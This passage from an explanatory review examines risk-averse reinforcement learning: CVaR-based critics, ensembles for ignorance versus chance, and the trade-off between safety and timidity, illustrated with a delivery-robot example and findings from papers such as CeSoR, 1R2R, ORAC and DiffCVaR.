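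The score fails when the critics' estimates agree without good reason. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) found that each critic needs its own network and learning target. Suppose pulling the lever is the second step of a task and the first step brings no reward. If each critic learns from its own estimate of the lever, the estimates differ as much for the first step as for the lever. If all the critics learn from the average estimate instead, their estimates for the first step all converge to 0.5, which hides the agent's ignorance. Ensembles that approximated separate networks with less compute didn't perform as well.

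### Why one quantile critic isn't enough

A single quantile critic's distribution doesn't record how much data it is based on, and for an untried action it is only an extrapolation from other actions. Suppose the critic trains on one pull of the lever, with a reward of 0.7, and one try of the trap, with a reward of 1. Its quantiles for each action move towards the observed reward and look equally certain, although those for the trap don't reflect its rare disaster.

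In *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) present O-RAAC, an algorithm with a quantile critic, a component that imitates the actions in the dataset, and an actor that can only adjust those imitated actions. The actor maximises CVaR at α = 0.1. To test how much the imitation matters, they also trained a version without it, on data from simulated robots that sometimes received large penalties for moving too fast or leaning too far.

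| Robot | CVaR of the policy that collected the data | CVaR without imitation | CVaR with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 9 | −55 | 214 |
| Walker | −56 | 55 | 751 |
| Hopper | 674 | 71 | 1,416 |

In a driving task where it could collect its own data, the version without imitation kept to the speed limit and achieved a CVaR of 48, compared with about 16 for an agent that maximised the mean. The cautious readout therefore worked when the agent could gather data on its own actions, but it didn't protect the agent from gaps in a fixed dataset.

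*RACER* (2024), which trains a robot car to drive fast, argues that ignorance contributes more than chance to catastrophic failures during training, while chance matters more once the policy has settled. It therefore uses an ensemble of distributional critics and trains them to predict widely spread returns for actions beyond the car's current limits, so that choosing actions by CVaR avoids them.

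### Optimism and pessimism from one rule

Dopamine neurons inspired another set of critics whose spread is easy to mistake for ignorance. Kobayashi (2024), in *DROP*, derives optimism and pessimism from one learning rule, which replaces the prediction error δ with

f(δ) = (e^(βδ) − 1) / β

A positive β makes a predictor optimistic, and a negative β makes it pessimistic. With β = −1, an error of +1 counts as 0.63 and an error of −1 as −1.72. Errors of +0.1 and −0.1 count almost equally, whereas the two-rate rule weights positive and negative errors in the same ratio whatever their size.

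For a single decision, the predictor stops drifting where the average of f(δ) is zero. That gives

V = (1/β) · ln E[e^(βR)]

This is the exponential criterion of risk-sensitive control. With β = −1, the even gamble is worth 0.38.

DROP trains nine such predictors and updates the actor with the median of their transformed errors. On six simulated robot tasks, it learned well every time, while a version with the two-rate rule generally did poorly. Kobayashi attributes the poor results to the abrupt change in the two-rate rule at δ = 0. But he had tuned the settings for DROP, and they made the imbalance more extreme for the two-rate rule (up to 4 to 1) than for DROP (about 5 to 2). He suggests that DROP might also fit recordings of dopamine neurons better, but he didn't test this.

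DROP's pessimistic predictors guard against randomness in outcomes. Their estimates stay below the gamble's mean however often the agent plays it, but all nine predictors would converge to the lever's payoff after enough pulls. Before the first pull, β has no effect on the lever's value because there have been no prediction errors to transform.

### One penalty for both

Some methods guard against chance and ignorance together. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, train an ensemble of models that predict what happens after each action, and the agent practises in these models. At each imagined step, their program 1R2R draws several possible next states from the ensemble and continues from one of the worst. The draws can differ because each model predicts a range of outcomes or because the models disagree. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, the score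 at α = 0.1 is

mean − 1.755 · √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

where σ_A is the standard deviation of the value due to chance and σ_E the standard deviation due to ignorance. With σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4, the penalty is 8.8. Enough data to remove all the ignorance would reduce it only to 5.3. Because 1R2R applies the penalty at every step, it uses the nested form of CVaR and can compound caution in the same way.

Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R on exchanging currency at a fluctuating rate and on choosing drug doses for simulated HIV patients. They also tested it with each part removed in turn.

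| Version | Currency: CVaR | Currency: mean | HIV: CVaR | HIV: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| One model, so chance only | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| No risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |

In the currency task, risk aversion doubled the CVaR but lowered the mean by a fifth. The ensemble made little difference, which suggests that most of the risk came from chance. In the HIV task, the full version did best on both measures, although the results of the reduced versions varied widely between training runs. On robot tasks with no randomness, where risk aversion was useful only as a guard against ignorance, training without it became unstable on several datasets.

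The combined penalty doesn't always give the best results. When random forces pushed a simulated walker hard and the data mixed mediocre with expert behaviour, 1R2R had a CVaR of 10.8, compared with 55.5 for conservative Q-learning, which ignores chance. Rigter and colleagues also chose each method's settings by testing agents in the real task, which an engineer couldn't do if they needed offline learning because experiments are dangerous.

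### How much pessimism still helps

Some recent agents do well with no penalty for ignorance. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximise its average return over an ensemble of 100 plausible models. The agent has a memory of the current episode, so it can infer which models fit.

The first test of the approach was a choice much like the gamble and the lever. The data covered only one option, which paid out half the time, and the models' predictions differed about ten times as much for the missing option. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chose the familiar option. Without a penalty, it briefly tried the other and kept it if it was better. Over 100 choices, trying the new option reduced the total reward slightly when that option was worse and increased it a lot when it was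 better.

Ni and colleagues then added penalties of different sizes on standard benchmarks. Higher scores are better.

| Penalty weight | D4RL running robots | NeoRL running robots | Robotic hand | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

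The comparison favours agents with no penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings without a penalty. There were also large exceptions to the averages. On one hopping dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The scores measure average return, so they don't show whether less pessimistic agents had worse failures.

The unpenalised agent simulates hundreds of steps ahead, but it still responds to ignorance by stopping when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It uses the critic's estimate only at the end of the simulated sequence. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but less than 0.01 after 500, so overestimation has little effect after a long sequence. When Ni and colleagues made the agent stop at a much lower level of disagreement, its average score on the D4RL running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5 and its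 value estimates became severely inflated.

Theory also suggests that pessimism is one solution among several. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) studies agents penalized for departing from a reference policy. Their error bound can contain a term that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Pessimism removes this term, but assuming more structure in the problem can remove it too.

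Which approach works better seems to depend on the data. The unpenalised agent was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets that covered a fair range of behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. The best pessimistic method also scored slightly higher than the unpenalised agent on the D4RL running tasks (83.6 against 80.1). Across all six mazes, the unpenalised agent scored 28.8, while the best pessimistic method that also learns a model of the environment scored 64.9.

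## When pessimism makes an agent safer and when it only makes it timid

Judging whether pessimism has made an agent safer requires comparing both harm and success. A robot that never leaves its charger meets every limit on mean cost or CVaR because it never hits anything, but it does nothing useful. Average return is also inadequate on its own, because it can be high despite a few disasters. An agent is safer than another if it causes less harm while succeeding about as often, and timid if it causes less harm mainly because it does less.

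Any agent can halve its harm by doing nothing on a random half of its days, but this also halves its successes. Caution is therefore useful only if it reduces harm by a larger proportion than it reduces successes.

### Three options and one setting

Suppose a delivery robot has three options each day. It can quit for 0, take a fast route that pays 10 but has a 2% chance of −100, or take a slow route that pays 6 but has a 0.1% chance of −100. On the fast route, a disaster is 110 worse than the usual outcome and makes up 0.02/α of the worst share. So for α of at least 0.02,

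CVaR_α(fast) = 10 − 110 · 0.02/α = 10 − 2.2/α

By the same reasoning, for α of at least 0.001,

CVaR_α(slow) = 6 − 106 · 0.001/α = 6 − 0.106/α

| α | Fast | Slow | Quit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 0 | Fast |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 0 | Slow |
| 0.1 | −12 | 4.9 | 0 | Slow |
| 0.02 | −100 | 0.7 | 0 | Slow |
| 0.01 | −100 | −4.6 | 0 | Quit |

The robot takes the fast route when α is above about 0.52, takes the slow route between about 0.018 and 0.52, and quits below that.

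Over 1,000 days, the fast route earns 9,800 and has 20 disasters on average, while the slow route earns 5,994 and has one. Switching from fast to slow therefore gives up about 200 in earnings for each disaster prevented. Quitting gives up about 6,000 more to prevent the one that remains. Increasing pessimism first makes the robot safer, then does little except stop it from working. A robot that took the fast route one day in twenty and stayed idle otherwise would also average one disaster, but it would earn only 490.

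If a disaster is no worse than a loss of 100, even the slow route isn't worth taking on average. A designer who prefers the slow route must believe that a disaster is worse than that, perhaps because it destroys the robot.

You can't tell from the value of α alone where the robot will start to quit. If the slow route had a 1% chance of disaster instead of 0.1%, the robot would quit at any α below about 0.18.

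### Successes that never reach the learner

Training can make an agent timid even when a safe way to succeed exists. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) showed how this happens in an earlier version of the guarded maze that McCarthy and colleagues used. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short route imposes a random penalty that averages 32. The short route has the better mean return, but the long route has the better CVaR at α = 0.05.

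| Agent | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the mean | 4 | −63 |
| Standard policy gradient on CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| Quantile critic, trained and used with CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR, Greenberg and colleagues' method | 2 | −7 |

An agent that neither reaches the goal nor meets the guard scores exactly −32. The two agents that ended with this score had a better CVaR than the one that maximised the mean, but they achieved it by not doing the task. CeSoR found the long route, which lowered the mean return by 2 points and raised the CVaR by 56.

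The standard CVaR method failed because it learned only from the worst episodes. It plays a batch of 400 episodes, keeps the 20 worst, and makes the actions in each of those less likely in proportion to how far its return fell below the 5% quantile. Once all 20 episodes return −32, the quantile is also −32, every difference is zero, and the policy stops changing. In some batches, up to half the episodes reached the goal by the long route, but none was ever among the worst 20.

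Larger batches don't fix this problem, which Greenberg and colleagues named "blindness to success". They prove that if a quarter of episodes share the lowest return, a learner using only the worst 5% of each batch of 400 episodes has less than a one in ten million chance of escaping within a million updates.

An obvious remedy is to tighten α gradually. CeSoR starts at α = 1 and lowers it steadily over the first 80% of training. Halfway through that period, with a target of 0.05, the learner uses the worst 210 episodes, which include some successes, instead of the worst 20. This wasn't enough on its own, because the agent learned the short route while α was high and had stopped trying the long one by the time α was low. CeSoR therefore also changes the training conditions, making guards appear more often and impose larger penalties, so the learner trains on successful episodes and hard conditions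 together. Changing the conditions without tightening α gradually also failed.

The same comparison is informative in a task where every agent must act. In this task, an agent rents servers to handle user requests, which surge about once in 72 episodes. The table sets the mean-maximising agent's costs to 100.

| Agent | Servers it usually rents | Average cost | Average cost in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
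| Policy gradient on the mean | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard policy gradient on CVaR | 8 | about 160 | about 67 |
| CeSoR | 5 | 107 | 56 |

The standard CVaR agent rents eight servers at all times. This reduces the worst costs, but CeSoR reduces them further for a fraction of the price by renting one spare server and adding more when a surge begins. In a driving task, the standard CVaR agent did worse than the mean-maximising agent even on CVaR, while CeSoR cut the CVaR of the cost by 28%.

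CeSoR's main limitation is that it requires control over the training conditions, as in a simulator. Later methods avoid this requirement. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but replaces any return above a cap with the cap itself. A trip along the long route is then recorded at the cap instead of being dropped from the data, so its return is still better than −32. The cap plays the same role as the target b in Bäuerle and Ott's formula. In some environments, results were sensitive to how low the cap could go.

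*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second way to estimate the same objective. CVaR is an average of low quantiles, and a program can learn quantiles step by step from all its episodes, good and bad. In the paper's maze, the standard method again failed to learn a reasonable policy. With 20 episodes per batch and α = 0.1, it had only two episodes to learn from at each update. Return capping earned high returns but didn't find the cautious route in all ten runs, even when given the correct cap. Luo and Delage's method quickly settled on the cautious route.

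It also did best at landing a simulated spacecraft and balancing a pole. However, the "risk" in all three tasks was random noise added to the reward, as likely to raise it as to lower it. The results show that an agent can learn to prefer steady rewards while still doing the task, which is slightly different from learning to avoid harm.

### Doubts the agent never tests

An agent can learn from all its successes and still be timid if it never tries the action that would succeed. This is the hot stove effect again, except that the agent overestimates a cost instead of underestimating a reward. In McCarthy and colleagues' maze, the cautious agent WCSAC often took neither route, probably because it overestimated the cost of the long one.

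Suppose the true cost of the long route is 4, the limit is 5, and two critics estimate the cost at 4 and 8. Their average, 6, is over the limit, so a cautious agent avoids the route and never corrects the second critic's estimate. McCarthy and colleagues' method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), subtracts a multiple of the critics' standard deviation from their average during exploration. The standard deviation here is 2, so subtracting twice that gives an estimate of 2, and the agent tries the route. The experience then corrects the second critic's estimate to 4.

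ORAC applies the same idea to reward, adding a multiple of the reward critics' disagreement to their estimate. It uses this optimism only to choose actions for gathering data, and limits how far those actions can stray from the cautious policy's. The agent meant for deployment still has to meet the CVaR limit.

Optimism helped most in the maze, where nearly all the runs now found the long route, and found it sooner. When the guard appeared 15% of the time, ORAC needed 230,000 steps on average and WCSAC needed 308,000, counting each failed run as 500,000. However, McCarthy and colleagues had made exploration easier for every agent by placing a small bonus in one corner of the maze after early agents got stuck.

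The gains were smaller elsewhere. When a robot had to press buttons among obstacles, ORAC earned slightly less reward than WCSAC (13.9 against 14.2) but lowered the average cost of the worst half of episodes from 11.9 to 9.6, just under the limit of 10. With a stricter α of 0.25, ORAC earned more reward (11.2 against 10.1) but had a higher tail cost (12.7 against 11.4), and both agents exceeded the limit. Optimistic exploration seems most useful when a safe route exists but is hard to find.

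Optimism about costs also means that the agent will sometimes incur them, so ORAC doesn't guarantee safety during training. This hardly matters in a simulator, but the delivery robot would learn about the fast route by having disasters on it.

An agent's untested doubt about another agent can come true because the agent acts on it. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bergerot, Romanczuk and Barfuss, 2026) models two hunters who each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that hunter gets −2 and the other gets 1. When each expects the other to cooperate half the time, both choices are worth 0.5 on average. A pessimist who gives above-average outcomes a quarter of the usual weight values cooperating at −1 and not cooperating at 0.2. Two such pessimists learn not to cooperate, and each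 is then right to distrust the other. They avoid the −2 but miss the 3 that two optimists would each have earned.

### Caution that multiplies over steps

A moderate α can also make an agent timid if the agent applies it repeatedly. Gagne and Dayan's nested agent, for example, accepted a sure loss to avoid a very unlikely one. At α = 0.1, the delivery robot takes the slow route. But if that route's 0.1% chance of disaster comes from three mishaps in a row, each with a 10% chance, nested CVaR gives the route a value of −100 and the robot quits.

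### Letting α depend on the situation

If a fixed α makes an agent too bold in some places and too timid in others, the agent could adjust α as it goes. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the best fixed α depended on the conditions in which an agent trained and was tested, and argued for adjusting it. *DRL-ORA* (2023) adjusts α between 0.1 and 1 according to how little the agent knows, and earned more reward on average than a standard quantile network when flying a simulated drone.

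The strongest result comes from *DiffCVaR*, in which Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot crossing a small area with 20 moving obstacles. A safety layer uses CVaR to stop the robot from closing in too fast on obstacles that might swerve, while changing its planned movement as little as possible. The robot learns how much risk to accept from each nearby obstacle and how wide a margin to leave. Wang and colleagues also tested versions with one or both of these settings fixed.

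| Risk level | Margin | Success | Collisions | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Adaptive | 97.0% | 2.6% | 14.4 s |
| Fixed | Adaptive | 92.0% | 7.6% | 13.0 s |
| Adaptive | Fixed | 85.4% | 14.0% | 13.0 s |
| Fixed | Fixed | 84.8% | 14.4% | 12.8 s |
| No safety layer | None | 80.4% | 19.6% | 6.4 s |

The fully adaptive robot is safer because it collides less and arrives more often. Adapting the risk level helped a lot only when the margin could adapt too. The robot's trips take more than twice as long as without the safety layer, although another comparison in the paper gives a time of 6.9 seconds for a robot with the same success and collision rates.

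These figures depend on the simulator giving the robot the true probabilities of the obstacles' movements. The method's formal guarantee adds little here, because the robot can accept a total risk of up to 0.5 every tenth of a second, and the proven chance of staying safe over a seven-second trip is then close to zero. By the simplest version of the bound, guaranteeing a 95% chance of safety would require limiting the risk to about 0.0007 per step. That limit could easily leave a robot in a crowd with no permitted movement.

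Hand-written rules for adjusting α have had weaker results. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly among indoor obstacles. A rule that lowered α near obstacles cut collisions from 7.5% to 5.2%, but it also cut successes from 84.0% to 75.7%. Most of the flights that no longer succeeded ran out of time. Grounding the drone on a random tenth of its flights would have lost about as many successes and reduced collisions by only 0.7 points. The rule reduced collisions by about 1.6 points more than that, but this difference is smaller than the variation between test sets.

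Zhang and colleagues had more success with very mild pessimism. Their agent scores each action by the lowest average that slightly unequal weights on the quantiles can give. On the hardest version of a boat-steering task, this raised successes from 82.7% to 86.7% and lowered collisions from 18.0% to 13.3%. They limit the weights' departure from equality to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.005, whereas CVaR at α = 0.25 departs by 1.39, nearly 300 times as much.

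### When caution doesn't protect

The boat results also show how strong caution can fail. With a standard quantile network in the hardest setting, lowering α from 1 to 0.25 cut the success rate from 73.3% to 17.3%. With Zhang and colleagues' own training method, it fell from 82.7% to 8.7%, and 90.7% of trips ended in collisions. They count leaving the area as a collision, so some of these boats may have left while avoiding obstacles instead of hitting them. Either way, the cautious boats were neither safe nor useful. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the readout, which discards three-quarters of the distribution. Another likely reason is that the standard network had learned its distributions while acting on the mean.

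A badly estimated tail can make the same agent reckless or timid. If the delivery robot had a run of lucky trips on the fast route, it would miss the risk of disaster there at any α, as with the trap. But if it tries the slow route 100 times and happens to have one disaster, it will estimate the risk at 1% instead of the true 0.1%. At α = 0.1, this lowers its score for the slow route from 4.9 to −4.6, so it quits.

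Avoiding a harm that the cost includes can also increase a harm that it omits. In McCarthy and colleagues' building, where the cost covered only temperature, both ORAC and WCSAC left more of the energy demand unmet during power cuts than the mean-limited agent did.

Quitting is a safe default only if nothing bad happens when the agent stops. Suppose the delivery robot carries medicine, and staying at home has a penalty of 30. The robot should then take the slow route at any α between about 0.003 and 0.52, including the α of 0.01 that previously made it quit. If the designer leaves out the penalty, a robot with an α of 0.01 will stay at home and look safe, but patients won't get their medicine.

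Stopping can be dangerous for robots in crowds too. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a robot using an older safety layer with a fixed risk level and no learning collided on 45% of its trips. They explain that such methods may find no movement that satisfies the constraint when uncooperative obstacles close in, so the robot can't get out of the way.

### Avoidance in animals and patients

When animals, people or robots avoid something, they miss the evidence that would correct their avoidance. Shen and Dayan's timid mice made short visits to the new object, so they had little chance to gather that evidence, much like WCSAC in the maze.

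ORAC's remedy resembles exposure therapy, in which a person deliberately faces a situation they fear, because both produce evidence that a cautious policy would never collect. The resemblance doesn't show that either one works, and it applies only to caution that comes from ignorance, not from the readout.

The comparison between robots and people fails when we have to define harm. An engineer defines a cost signal for the robot, sets a limit and records every violation. There is no agreed cost signal for a person who turns down a party invitation. The evening might have brought humiliation, friendship or boredom, and people differ in how much each of these matters to them. A therapist and a patient can discuss how much each outcome matters to the patient, but they can't determine this from a recording of dopamine neurons.

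Caution may also suit a more dangerous environment than the one where researchers observe it. Suppose a mouse gains 1 by investigating a new object and loses 100 if a predator is hiding behind it. The mouse should stay away if more than about 1% of such objects hide predators. If 2% do, a mouse that always stays away is making the right choice, though it would look timid in a laboratory arena without predators.

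The environment also affects how well a pessimist can tell good options from better ones. Bergerot and colleagues simulated agents choosing between two options that lead to either a reward or a punishment. In a rich environment, the options pay off 90% and 70% of the time, and in a poor one 30% and 10%. A pessimist that divides the odds of winning by five values the options like this, on a scale from 0 (always punished) to 1 (always rewarded):

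| Environment | Better option | Worse option | Gap | Gap for an unbiased agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Poor | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

An agent picks the better option more reliably when the gap between the options' learned values is wider. Pessimism therefore helps where most outcomes are good, but leaves an agent nearly indifferent between options where most outcomes are bad. This might help explain why a pessimistic person in bad circumstances sees little point in choosing carefully. However, Bergerot and colleagues report simulations, not data from patients, and their task involves finding rewards more than avoiding danger.

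Bergerot and colleagues also describe a trap in a task where a risky action gives a larger immediate reward but can lead to a barren state. For some settings, a strongly pessimistic agent keeps choosing the safe action even though the risky strategy is worth more by the agent's own pessimistic estimate. They suggest that similar traps might contribute to compulsive behaviour. The idea is speculative, partly because some of the points where the model gets stuck depend on how coarsely it divides up the possible returns.

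The test is harder to apply to a person than one would expect from any of these models. An engineer can run a bold robot and a cautious one through the same 1,000 simulated days and count what each achieved and broke. When a person stays home for the evening, neither they nor their therapist can observe what would have happened if they had gone out, including any harm that staying home prevented.
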